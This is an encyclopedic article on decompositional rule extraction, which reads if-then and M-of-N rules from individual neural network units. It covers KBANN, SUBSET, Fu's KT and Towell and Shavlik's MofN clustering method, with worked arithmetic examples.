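# Decompositional rule extraction: reading symbolic rules from individual hidden and output units of a neural network

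## What does it mean to read a rule from a single unit?

Decompositional rule extraction is a family of methods that turn a trained neural network into if-then rules, one artificial neuron at a time. For each neuron, they work out which combinations of inputs switch it on and write those combinations down as rules. Joining the rules of all the neurons then gives a description of the whole network. The founding work dates from 1988 to 1999, when many networks were small enough that a researcher could hope to read every neuron. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks by any method. They found a burst of work in the 1990s, a decline, and a recent revival as interest in interpretability returned. Most of the methods they found suit shallow networks.

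The motive for extracting rules has not changed much. A trained network stores what it has learned as a long list of numbers, which does not show why the network gives a particular answer. An expert can check a rule, dispute it, or copy it into another system.

### The unit as a yes-no condition

A unit is one artificial neuron. It receives k inputs, x₁ to xₖ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias, b:

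net = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b

It then passes this sum through an activation function. In most of the early work this is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net))

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the chapter that popularised backpropagation, used this form. Backpropagation is the standard way of training networks with hidden units, which sit between the input units that carry the facts of a case and the output units that give the answer. The activation is 0.5 at a net sum of 0, 0.993 at +5 and 0.007 at −5. So a unit whose sum stays well away from zero is nearly on, or firing, when the sum is positive and nearly off when it is negative. Some papers subtract a threshold where this equation adds a bias, which only flips the sign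 of b.

For example, a unit might have three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, with a weight of 10 on each input and a bias of −15. With one input on, the sum is −5 and the unit is off. With two on, the sum is +5 and the unit is on, and a third input raises the sum further. We can therefore use the three weights and the bias, without any data, to read the rule "if at least two of A, B and C are on, the unit fires".

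If the weight on C changes to −10 and everything else stays the same, A and B together still give +5, but only while C is off. When C is on, the sum drops to −5. The rule becomes "if A and B are on and C is off, the unit fires". "A and B" is not enough here, because a rule read from a unit must hold whatever the values of the unmentioned inputs. A set of conditions that meets this requirement is called a sufficient subset, and it is minimal if no condition can be removed without making it insufficient. Each condition in the if-part of a rule is called an antecedent.

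With 0/1 inputs, a positively weighted input can only help the unit fire, so it can appear in a rule only as "on", and a negatively weighted input can appear only as "off". Checking the signs of the weights therefore eliminates a large share of the candidate rules before any search begins.

Researchers also code inputs as −1 for off and +1 for on. An input that is off then contributes its weight with the sign reversed, rather than contributing nothing as it does under 0/1 coding. Halving every weight and adding half the sum of the old weights to the bias converts a unit from 0/1 to −1/+1 coding without changing its behaviour. The two-out-of-three unit above then has weights of 5, 5 and 5 and a bias of 0. Two inputs on and one off give 5 + 5 − 5 = 5, the same sum as before. Hidden units in such a network normally use a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to +1, so that their outputs follow the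 same code. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1995), found that the choice of coding has a large effect on how many candidate rules their method must consider.

### Conjunctions and M-of-N rules

The plainest kind of rule is a conjunction: if A and B and not C, then X. Several conjunctions with the same conclusion amount to an OR between them, and any yes-no function of yes-no inputs can take this form. The trouble is length. "At least two of A, B and C" already needs three conjunctions:

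- if A and B, then X
- if A and C, then X
- if B and C, then X

An M-of-N rule packs these into one line, "if 2 of {A, B, C} then X", where "2 of" always means at least two. With M = 1 the rule is an OR of its antecedents, and with M = N it is an AND. The saving grows quickly, and "5 of" a list of ten antecedents stands for 252 separate conjunctions of five conditions each.

This form suits units because a unit sums its weighted inputs. If several inputs have about the same weight, it matters only how many of them are on. The list can also include negated conditions. For example, the unit with the weight of −10 on C computes 3 of {A, B, not C}.

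Not every unit fits the pattern. With weights of 20 on A, 10 on B and 10 on C, and a bias of −15, a unit fires if A is on or if B and C both are. The natural reading is "A, or both B and C", an AND nested inside an OR. Some functions can't be computed by a single unit at all. The second of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests for learning programs, is to recognize when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. A single unit can't do this because turning on a second attribute would have to push the sum above zero and turning on a third would have to push it back down, but each weight has only one sign. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) expresses the concept either as 15 conjunctions of six antecedents each or as a single rule with two M-of-N parts, which require at least two of the six and not at least three of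 them.

### Two assumptions, and networks that start with names

The discussion so far assumes that inputs are fully on or fully off. This is true by design for the input units of many problems, but it may not hold for a unit deeper in the network, whose inputs are the activations of other units. Suppose that A, B and C in the first example were hidden units, each with an activation of 0.5. The sum would be exactly 0 and the unit's own activation would be 0.5. The 2-of-3 rule would not cover this case, because it requires each input to be either on or off.

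Towell and Shavlik explicitly assume that every hidden and output unit has an activation near one or near zero (the Boolean-unit assumption). Each connection then contributes either its full weight or nothing, so reading a rule from a unit means finding which sets of weights overcome the bias. They did not consider this assumption very restrictive, because a small change to the logistic function brings it closer to a step function. For instance, multiplying the net sum by 5 raises the activation for a sum of 1 from 0.731 to 0.993. Rumelhart and colleagues had seen some support for the assumption in their experiments, where hidden units naturally tended towards extreme values, though they could settle on intermediate ones when the problem required it.

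Towell and Shavlik's other assumption is that training does not much alter what a unit stands for. This only makes sense if the unit stood for something before training, and units in an ordinary network don't, because their weights start as small random numbers. Towell and Shavlik's networks, however, came from KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), a program that builds a network from existing written rules.

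Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, gives a small example with three rules:

- a holds if b and c hold
- b holds if d, e and f hold
- c holds if f and g hold

KBANN turns the final conclusion, a, into an output unit, the intermediate conclusions b and c into hidden units, and the basic facts into input units. Each antecedent becomes a connection with a large weight, and KBANN sets the weights and biases so that a unit is highly active only when the rules support its conclusion. For example, b could have weights of 10 on d, e and f and a bias of −25, so that its net input is +5 when all three are active and −5 when only two are. When several rules share one conclusion, KBANN adds units to represent the alternatives. It also adds connections of zero or very low weight between units that the rules do not link, including connections from inputs that no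 rule mentions, so that training can add what the rules left out.

The network therefore starts as a restatement of the rules. Training on examples then corrects it, and extraction turns the corrected network back into rules. One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network had 228 input units, four for each of the 57 positions in a DNA sequence. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required contact at two sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10", and a suitable "conformation" of the DNA. These rules were so strict that they labelled none of the 106 examples as promoters, although half of them were. After training, the top rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted required only "minus 10" and "minus 35", without the conformation condition. A biologist can interpret this change because the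 hidden units have names.

The names can also mislead readers. If the starting rules lack a concept that the task needs, training may repurpose an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's old label will no longer match its meaning. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were "usually" quite stable in the networks they examined, but they listed large shifts among the limitations of their method. When meanings shift, the rules may still describe the network accurately but give the reader a wrong idea of what it has learned, whereas when units are not on-off, the rules can misdescribe the network itself.

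### Inside the network or outside it

In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) sorted rule extraction methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic, according to how much of the network's interior they use. The field still uses this scheme. In El Mekkaoui and colleagues' description of it, decompositional methods extract rules at each hidden and output unit and then combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. A well-known example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, which queries the network and grows a decision tree that approximates its responses. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

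A pedagogical method requires only the network's outputs, and it does not describe what any hidden unit does. Decompositional methods produce rules whose steps closely match those of the network, but they need a network suited to unit-by-unit extraction. Thrun, who proposed a method that does not work unit by unit, pointed out that few connections and on-off activations make this kind of extraction easier, and that some researchers used special training procedures or architectures to get them. He objected that the approach does not carry over to arbitrary networks trained by backpropagation.

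Researchers judge rules on three measures, whatever method produced them. Two of these are accuracy, which is how often the rules give the correct answer on a set of cases, and fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Rules with the same fidelity can differ in accuracy. Suppose that a network is right on 90 of 100 yes-no cases and the rules agree with it on 90. The rules are right on all 100 cases if the network was wrong on the 10 where they disagree, but on only 80 if the network was right on those 10. Accuracy matters to someone who just wants a good classifier, but anyone trying to understand the network needs fidelity.

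Comprehensibility is harder to measure precisely than the other criteria. Researchers count the rules and the antecedents per rule, and sometimes, as Towell and Shavlik did, also read individual rules to see whether they make sense. Making rules easier to understand tends to reduce their fidelity. A trained unit usually has many small weights that short rules leave out, but together these weights can move the unit's weighted sum across zero. Rules that omit them will therefore sometimes fire when the unit does not, or fail to fire when it does. The only sure way to prevent these errors is to reproduce the unit with all its weights, which makes it no easier to understand.

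### Where the methods came from

Gallant's *Connectionist expert systems* (1988) described a network-based expert system that could justify its conclusions with if-then rules. Also in 1988, Saito and Nakano extracted rules from a network for medical diagnosis. According to Towell and Shavlik, these rules went directly from inputs to outputs because Saito and Nakano had no prior rules with which to name the hidden units. Fu published a related method in 1991, and Towell and Shavlik grouped the two as methods that search for subsets of weights large enough to make a unit fire. Towell and Shavlik's own method groups similar weights first, which lets it produce M-of-N rules directly. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991) took a different approach, which they called the connectionist scientist game. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes it as training a network, extracting rules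 by analysing the weights, and injecting the rules back into the network. Alexander and Mozer later developed McMillan's way of comparing weights with ready-made patterns.

### Reading a whole network: exclusive or

The smallest network worth reading computes exclusive or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Like "exactly two of six", it is beyond any single unit. Alexander and Mozer discuss a version with one hidden unit, H, in which the output unit receives both inputs directly as well as the signal from H. Rumelhart and colleagues had given weights by hand for a network of this shape. Both inputs enter the hidden unit with a weight of 1, and its bias is −1.5. They enter the output unit with a weight of 1 as well, H enters it with a weight of −2, and the output bias is −0.5. With 0/1 coding and units that switch cleanly at zero, the sums are:

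| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | off | −0.5 | off |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | off | +0.5 | on |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | off | +0.5 | on |
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | on | −0.5 | off |

(With logistic units these sums are too close to zero. Multiplying every weight and bias by ten brings all the activations within 0.01 of 0 or 1.)

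The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, so its rule is "H if input 1 and input 2". The output unit takes H as a third input. If H is on, the output unit's sum stays at or below zero even when both inputs are on. If H is off, either input is enough to bring the sum above zero. The output unit's rule is therefore "output if at least 1 of {input 1, input 2}, and not H". This is a nested rule, an OR inside an AND, and no plain M-of-N rule can express it. Replacing H with the hidden unit's rule gives "at least one input is on, and not both", which is XOR.

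Training may not produce these rules. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network of the same shape for 558 passes through the four cases. The hidden unit, H, ended with a weight of −6.4 from each input and a positive bias, so it fires when neither input is on. The output unit had weights of −4.2 from each input and −9.4 from H, with a bias of 6.3. It is on unless H is on or both inputs are on, so its rule is "output if at least 1 of {not input 1, not input 2}, and not H". Substituting for H gives "at least one input is off, and not both", which is XOR. Neither unit has the same rule as its counterpart in the hand-built network.

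## How does a search over subsets of weights find a unit's rules?

The most direct way to find a unit's rules is to try combinations of input conditions and keep the ones that make the unit fire. Saito and Nakano searched this way, as did Fu. Towell and Shavlik built their own version to compare with their M-of-N method. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe these "subset-type" algorithms as a widely adopted way to extract rules unit by unit.

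The simplest version checks sets of conditions in order of size, starting with single conditions, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on up to the full list. Each set that guarantees on its own that the unit fires becomes a rule. At the end, the algorithm deletes every rule that contains all the conditions of a shorter one, since the shorter rule already covers the same cases.

The earlier unit has weights of 20, 10 and 10 on A, B and C and a bias of −15. The search finds A first, then the three pairs, and then all three inputs together. Three of these five sets add unnecessary conditions to A. Deleting those three sets leaves two rules, "if A" and "if B and C".

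### Checking a set of conditions

A rule must hold for any values of the inputs it omits, so the check uses the worst case, in which omitted inputs with positive weights are off and those with negative weights are on. If the sum still exceeds zero, the set is sufficient.

Towell and Shavlik's example is a unit with equal weights on B, C and D and the negative of that weight on E. Suppose that the weights are 2, 2, 2 and −2 and the bias is −3. The worst case of all has B, C and D off and E on, which gives −2 − 3 = −5. Requiring B, C or D to be on raises this lowest possible sum by 2, and so does requiring E to be off. The search therefore goes as follows:

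| Conditions in the set | Number of sets | Lowest possible sum | Sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | no |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | no |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | +3 | yes |

Five sets pass the check. The set of four conditions adds nothing to the sets of three, so the algorithm deletes it and returns four rules:

- if B and C and D, the unit fires
- if B and C and not E, the unit fires
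- if B and D and not E, the unit fires
- if C and D and not E, the unit fires

These are all the ways of choosing three conditions out of four, so together they amount to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}".

The same arithmetic works for any unit with 0/1 inputs. The lowest possible sum is the bias plus all the negative weights, and each condition in a rule raises it by the size of one weight, ignoring the sign. A set S of conditions is therefore sufficient when

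(sum of |wᵢ| over the inputs in S) > −b + (sum of |wⱼ| over all inputs with negative weights)

In the example, the right-hand side is 3 + 2 = 5 and each condition contributes 2. So finding a unit's minimal rules means finding every group of weights whose sum exceeds a fixed total but no longer does if any one weight is removed.

### What the signs rule out

The search never tried "B off" or "E on" as a condition because the signs of the weights had already ruled these out. If each input could appear in a rule as on, as off or not at all, four inputs would give 3⁴ = 81 candidate rules. Because the sign of each weight determines whether its input can appear as on or as off, there are only 2⁴ = 16. For ten inputs, the number falls from 59,049 to 1,024, though it still doubles with each additional input.

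The shortcut works for a single unit but not for a whole network, because one input can reach the output by several routes. In the hand-built XOR network, input 1 raises the output unit's sum directly but can lower it through H. Rules that go straight from inputs to output therefore need both input 1 and its negation, as in "input 1 and not input 2" and "input 2 and not input 1". Saito and Nakano wrote rules of this kind, so they couldn't use the signs of individual weights to narrow their search.

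### The SUBSET procedure

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier paper on KBANN networks, described SUBSET as an exhaustive search over the links into a unit. Towell and Shavlik's 1993 version searches less by using branch and bound, a standard technique that abandons a line of search once it can't lead to a solution.

Suppose a unit has positive weights of 5, 4, 1 and 1 and a bias of −8. Without the 5, the other weights add up to only 6, so the search can discard all eight sets that leave it out. With the 5 but without the 4, the total is at most 7, so the search can discard four more sets, which means two sums are enough to eliminate 12 of the 16 possible sets.

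SUBSET carries out these steps for every hidden and output unit:

1. Find sets of positively weighted inputs whose weights are large enough to overcome the bias, and stop after a preset number of them.
2. For each positive set, find the minimal sets of negatively weighted inputs that would stop the unit from firing after all. Stop after a second preset number.
3. Write a rule that the unit fires when the whole positive set is on and none of these blocking sets is fully on.

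In the B, C, D, E example, B and C together give a sum of +1. E would lower this to −1, so E is a blocking set and the rule becomes "B and C and not E". The other two pairs work the same way. All three positive inputs together give +3, and E can only reduce this to +1, so "B and C and D" needs no further condition. The search must therefore keep {B, C, D} even though it contains {B, C}, and only the blocking sets have to be minimal.

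Blocking sets with several members need an extra step. Suppose a positive set gives a sum of +3 and E, F and G each have a weight of −2. None of them can stop the unit alone, but any two can. SUBSET then creates a new condition, Z, and writes three rules for it: "if E and F then Z", "if E and G then Z" and "if F and G then Z". The main rule is that the unit fires if the positive set is on and Z is false. If the search keeps at most p positive sets, and at most n blocking sets for each, it can produce up to p × (1 + n) rules per unit.

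Towell and Shavlik called SUBSET a "straw man" for comparison with their own method, but they also considered subset algorithms the state of the art in the published literature.

### Fu's KT algorithm

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced the KT (Knowledgetron) algorithm, which handles networks with or without hidden layers. Fu applied it successfully to detecting wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) with infrared sensors.

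*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the steps of KT's search. KT divides a unit's inputs into positive and negative ones according to the signs of their weights. It then looks for sets of positive inputs that can push the unit's activation above a preset level, β, when all the negative inputs are off. For each such set, it looks for negative inputs that must be off to keep the activation above β even when all the other negative inputs are on. If x₁ and x₃ are the chosen positive inputs and x₂ and x₅ are the negative inputs that must be off, the rule is "if x₁ and x₃ and not x₂ and not x₅, the unit fires".

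With β at 0.5, KT finds the same four rules as SUBSET for the B, C, D, E unit, but it records the negative inputs differently. SUBSET lists combinations that would stop the unit from activating, while KT lists inputs whose absence guarantees that the rule holds.

A higher β can change the result. If β is 0.9, the sum must exceed about 2.2, which this unit reaches only when B, C and D are on and E is off. KT would then return a single rule with four conditions. If we multiply all the weights and the bias by 5, the sums of +1 become +5, the activations rise to 0.993, and KT would find the four shorter rules again.

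All these are confirming rules, which conclude that the unit is on. KT also extracts disconfirming rules, which conclude that it is off. To find them, it reverses the search, starting with the negative inputs and then adding the positive ones. The example unit is off whenever any two of the conditions "B off", "C off", "D off" and "E on" hold, so it has six disconfirming rules with two conditions each.

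If the search found every confirming rule, disconfirming rules would be redundant, because the unit would be off in every case that no confirming rule covered. If the search stops early, however, the unit may be off in an uncovered case, or the search may have missed a rule. Disconfirming rules help to distinguish these possibilities. They are also useful for hidden units. The output unit of the hand-built XOR network fires only if H is off, so to express this in terms of the inputs we need the rules for when H is off, "if not input 1" and "if not input 2". *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes KT as a backward pass of this sort, which starts at the output and searches layer by layer for rules that confirm or negate it.

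Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, formalized the interpretation of networks with definitions, an algorithm and a proof that the algorithm is sound. A sound extraction algorithm returns only rules that the network obeys, though it may miss some of them.

### What limits on the search lose

According to Towell and Shavlik, every implementation of the subset search used a shortcut to keep the number of combinations manageable. The most common was a limit on the number of antecedents. KT has such a limit, and Saito and Nakano allowed at most four antecedents per rule. Towell and Shavlik warned that the method could "drown researchers in a sea of rules". Even with their limit, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one output unit in a network with 23 outputs.

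A ceiling can also leave a unit with no rules. A unit with ten inputs, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of −9 fires when at least five inputs are on, so its shortest rules have five conditions. A search with a ceiling of four finds no rules, and the resulting description implies that the unit never fires.

Towell and Shavlik objected that a length limit suited to one problem may not suit another. The starting rules for one of their two DNA problems suggested that some rules would need many antecedents, and even the lowest safe limit could have required considering more than 100,000 sets. They therefore limited the number of rules in SUBSET instead of their length.

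That kind of limit can make the rules disagree with the unit. If the search kept only 100 of the 252 five-condition rules for the ten-input unit, each rule would be correct, but together they would miss 152 of the cases with exactly five inputs on, because each of those cases matches only one of the 252 rules. Omitting a blocking set makes a rule fire when the unit is off. In the example with E, F and G, this would happen with E and G on if SUBSET recorded that E and F block the unit but stopped before recording E and G. Towell and Shavlik chose limits that gave about 300 rules for each of their DNA problems, and noted that matching the network more closely would generally require many more.

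Saito and Nakano's way of testing rules could introduce errors too. They turned on the inputs that a candidate rule listed as on, left all others off, and checked that the network gave the rule's answer. They then turned on the inputs that the rule listed as off and checked that the answer changed. Both checks leave unmentioned inputs off, so they can miss an input that counts against the answer when it is on. Suppose a network gives the answer only if P is on and Q, R and S are all off, and the search allows at most two negated conditions. The candidate "P and not Q and not R" passes both checks, but it is wrong when S is also on.

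Saito and Nakano also limited the search to combinations of conditions that occurred in the training examples. If no example had both P and Q on, they skipped the rule "if P and Q" and every rule that added conditions to it. This is reasonable if the rules are only used to classify similar cases, but it is a more serious loss if they are meant to show what the network would do in unfamiliar ones, since the network also gives answers for combinations that never occurred in training.

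### Later alternatives

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules reproduces the network's decision on every possible input, provided that the inputs are categories such as colour or size. It uses a separate 0/1 input for each category. In their example, a network judges whether a tomato is ripe, and one hidden unit has this weighted sum:

4 × red + 1 × yellow + 1 × small + 2 × medium + 2 × big − 5

Every tomato in the example has exactly one colour and exactly one size. The smallest weight within each group is therefore a contribution that the unit always receives, and we can move it into the bias:

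3 × red + 1 × medium + 1 × big − 3

This step leaves no negative weights, so no rule needs a negated condition. The search then sorts the weights within each group and tries the largest first. Red alone brings the sum to 0, which is not enough, so the unit fires for red tomatoes that are medium or big.

NN2Rules must go through the features in a fixed order. A rule can include size only after it specifies a colour, so if a unit depended on size alone, NN2Rules would still produce separate rules for red and yellow tomatoes. The fixed order makes it easier to combine the rules of different units, but the rules are not always minimal.

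*Multi-Channel Parallel Adaptation Theory for Rule Discovery* presents CFRule, an algorithm that avoids the search. It scales each set of input weights so that the largest has magnitude 1, keeps the inputs whose weights reach a chosen magnitude, and joins them into one rule. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. However, it depends on a special way of combining evidence and, according to the paper, does not apply to ordinary sigmoid networks. For example, the B, C, D, E unit has scaled weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the algorithm would return "B and C and D and not E" and miss the four cases in which only three of these conditions hold.

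### Many rules for one pattern

The subset search finds those cases, but it spreads a simple pattern over four rules. The same thing happened with Towell and Shavlik's promoter network. In one shortened set of rules, SUBSET produced three rules for "minus 35", each requiring a different pair of the same three intermediate conditions. Together they are equivalent to one 2-of-3 rule. Its much longer list for "minus 10" approximated a 3-of-7 rule. Towell and Shavlik noticed that M-of-N patterns often appeared in SUBSET's output, so they developed a method that looks for such rules directly.

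## How does clustering the weights shrink the search?

If two inputs to a unit have the same weight, swapping them never changes whether the unit fires. Inputs with weights of 6.0 and 6.2 are nearly interchangeable too. MofN, Towell and Shavlik's method, relies on this. It sorts a unit's weights into weight clusters, which are groups of weights with similar values, and replaces each weight with the average of its cluster. It then only has to count how many inputs in each cluster are on. Towell and Shavlik expected this to work because of the patterns in SUBSET's output and because earlier experiments suggested that neural networks learn M-of-N concepts well.

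### The six steps

MofN works as follows:

1. Group the weights of each hidden and output unit into clusters.
2. Set every weight to the average of its cluster.
3. Delete the clusters that make no difference to whether the unit fires.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write one rule for each unit from its bias and remaining weights.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule so that it contains no weights.

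*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, which uses the method's earlier name, NofM, illustrates the steps with a seven-input unit. The unit's weights are, in order, 6.2, 1.2, 6.0, 1.0, 1.0, 6.0 and 1.2, and its bias is −10.9.

Clustering starts with each weight in its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are closer than 0.25. In this unit the identical weights merge first, which leaves clusters at 1.0, 1.2, 6.0 and 6.2. The clusters at 1.0 and 1.2 are only 0.2 apart, so they merge, as do those at 6.0 and 6.2. The two remaining clusters are almost 5 apart, so the merging stops. After averaging, inputs 1, 3 and 6 share a weight of about 6.1, and inputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 share a weight of 1.1.

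Negative weights can join the same clusters as positive ones. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes the distance between two clusters as the difference between their average magnitudes, so 2 and −2 count as equal, although each weight keeps its sign. The unit from the subset search has inputs B, C, D and E with weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a bias of −3, so its weights form a single cluster. From this cluster, MofN directly produces "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", which the subset search expressed as four rules.

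Averaging can change a unit's behaviour, especially when the clusters are large. Suppose a cluster has 40 weights, half of them 1.0 and half 1.2. Averaging sets them all to 1.1, so each changes by only 0.1. But if the 20 inputs with the larger weights are on and the others are off, they contribute 24 with the original weights and 22 with the averaged ones, a difference that can easily switch a unit on or off.

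### Deleting clusters

In the seven-input unit, the four small weights can add at most 4.4 to the sum. Whether this matters depends on how many of the inputs with large weights are on:

| Large-weight inputs on | Sum with all small-weight inputs off | Sum with all small-weight inputs on | Does the unit fire? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10.9 | −6.5 | no |
| 1 | −4.8 | −0.4 | no |
| 2 | +1.3 | +5.7 | yes |
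| 3 | +7.4 | +11.8 | yes |

MofN deletes the small weights because they never change the sign of the sum. With one large-weight input on, the unit is 4.8 short of firing, and the small weights add at most 4.4. Checking that 4.4 is less than 10.9 would not be enough. If the bias were −10.3 instead, the unit would be only 4.2 short, so the small weights could make it fire and MofN would have to keep the cluster.

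Towell and Shavlik's arithmetic test makes this comparison for each cluster. It calculates the most that the cluster can contribute and checks whether that amount could switch the unit on or off at any total the unit's other weights can reach. The test covers every possible input, so a deletion it allows can't change when the averaged unit fires. Towell and Shavlik point out that the procedure closely resembles SUBSET, except that clustering leaves far fewer combinations to check.

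Many clusters pass the arithmetic test even though they hardly ever matter. MofN therefore also tests the clusters on the training examples. It runs each example through the clustered network and sets the input from each cluster to zero in turn. If zeroing a cluster's input doesn't switch the unit on or off for any example, MofN deletes that cluster.

This is riskier, because a cluster that made no difference on the training examples may matter for an unfamiliar case. With a bias of −10.3, the seven-input unit depends on its small weights in only three of its 128 possible input patterns, those with one large-weight input and all four small-weight inputs on. If none of these patterns occurs in the training examples, MofN deletes the cluster, and the resulting rule is wrong for all three. Saito and Nakano took a similar risk when they searched only for combinations that occurred in their training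 data.

Towell and Shavlik report that the two tests together usually leave fewer than a tenth of the original connections by the time MofN retrains the biases.

### Retraining the biases

Clusters that are unnecessary individually may still matter together. Suppose a unit's sum is +3 for some training example and two clusters each contribute +2. Removing either one alone leaves the sum positive, at +1. If MofN tests the clusters separately and neither removal changes the output for any other example, it can delete both, and the sum drops to −1. Averaging can cause similar errors. According to Towell and Shavlik, a network altered in these ways can make significantly more mistakes than it did at the end of training.

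To correct for this, MofN freezes the weights to keep the clusters intact and retrains only the biases by backpropagation. In the example, raising the bias by 4 would restore the original sum of +3. But a new bias shifts the unit's sum by the same amount for every input, so it can't fix errors that need shifts in opposite directions.

During this step, Towell and Shavlik also multiply the net sum by 5 or more, which brings the units closer to the on-off behaviour that the rules assume.

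The seven-input unit doesn't need a new bias. Its rule is "the unit fires if 6.1 × (number of true inputs among 1, 3 and 6) > 10.9". One true input contributes 6.1 and two contribute 12.2, so the rule simplifies to "2 of {1, 3, 6}".

In this case, the simplified rule also matches the unit's original weights. With only one of the three inputs on, the largest possible sum is 6.2 + 4.4 − 10.9 = −0.3. With two on, the smallest is 6.0 + 6.0 − 10.9 = +1.1.

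### Counting inputs instead of listing them

Seven inputs can be on or off in 2⁷ = 128 ways. Once they form a cluster of three and a cluster of four, only the number of active inputs in each cluster matters. The smaller cluster can have from zero to three inputs on and the larger from zero to four, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of counts.

A cluster of n inputs has n + 1 possible counts, and the number of combinations to check is the product of n + 1 over all the clusters. A unit with 30 inputs in three clusters of ten has 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations of counts, compared with more than a billion on-off patterns. According to *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991), a primary advantage of the method is that it does not need to search exhaustively through combinations of connections.

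The saving depends on how well the weights cluster. If all seven weights were at least 0.25 apart, each cluster would have one member, either off or on, and there would again be 2⁷ = 128 combinations.

A larger merging distance would produce fewer clusters but a less accurate rule. For example, if the distance were 6, all seven weights of the example unit would merge into one cluster with an average of about 3.2. With a bias of −10.9, the rule would then require at least four of the seven inputs to be on. It would miss the case where only inputs 1 and 3 are on, which makes the original unit fire.

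### From weighted sums to plain rules

Simplification takes more work when several clusters remain. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a rule for a conclusion, A:

A if 10 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z)

This unit also has clusters of four and three, so there are 20 sums to check:

| True of {X, Y, Z} | 0 of {B, C, D, E} | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
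| 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

Fifteen of the sums exceed 10, but most of them add conditions that the unit doesn't need. Only three are minimal, in the sense that lowering either count would bring the sum below 10: the 10.2 in the top row, the 12.1 in the third and the 10.5 in the fourth. Each becomes a rule:

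- A if 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A if 1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A if X and Y and Z

Without M-of-N notation, describing the same unit would take 19 conjunctions. There are six ways to choose two of B, C, D and E, and 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose one of those four and two of X, Y and Z. The last rule is already a single conjunction.

Sometimes removing the weights makes a rule harder to read. If a single weighted rule would turn into more than five simpler ones, MofN leaves it in numeric form. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* describes a stricter policy, under which rules that break up into several combinations of M-of-N conditions keep their weights. Towell and colleagues, for example, show a unit with a weight of 6.1 on B, C and E, a weight of 3.2 on A, D, F and G, and a bias of −10, and they leave its rule as a weighted sum. Under the five-rule limit, it would become three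 rules:

- if 2 of {B, C, E}, the unit fires
- if 1 of {B, C, E} and 2 of {A, D, F, G}, the unit fires
- if A and D and F and G, the unit fires

With two clusters, the number of rules is at most one more than the size of the smaller cluster. MofN therefore reaches the limit only if both clusters have at least five members or there are more than two clusters.

An unlucky split can produce a numeric rule even when a simple one exists. Suppose five inputs have a weight of 5.0, five have a weight of 4.7, and the bias is −23. Any five inputs add up to at least 23.5, and any four to at most 20, so the unit is exactly a 5-of-10 rule. But the two groups' weights differ by 0.3, which is slightly too much for them to merge. The scan then finds six minimal combinations of counts, ranging from five inputs in the first group and none in the second to the reverse. Six rules are over the limit, so MofN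 returns a weighted sum of the two counts instead of the 5-of-10 rule.

Rules can also contain unnecessary antecedents. Craven and Shavlik's *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction Pruning* adds a step that prunes them from the finished rules.

### Networks whose weights don't start in clusters

MofN suited KBANN networks because their weights are clustered before training. According to Craven, connections that come from the starting rules have weights near 4 or −4, and all the others have weights near 0. Training loosens these clusters, but experiments suggest that it doesn't usually destroy them. Ordinary networks start with small random weights, and standard backpropagation has no mechanism for clustering them. Craven notes that when Towell tried MofN on ordinary networks, it did not produce small sets of accurate rules.

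Randomly initialised units can also lead to needless double negatives in the extracted rules. Towell and colleagues encountered this when they added extra hidden units to a KBANN network. Such a unit may learn to activate when a pattern is absent, and the next unit may respond when that unit is off.

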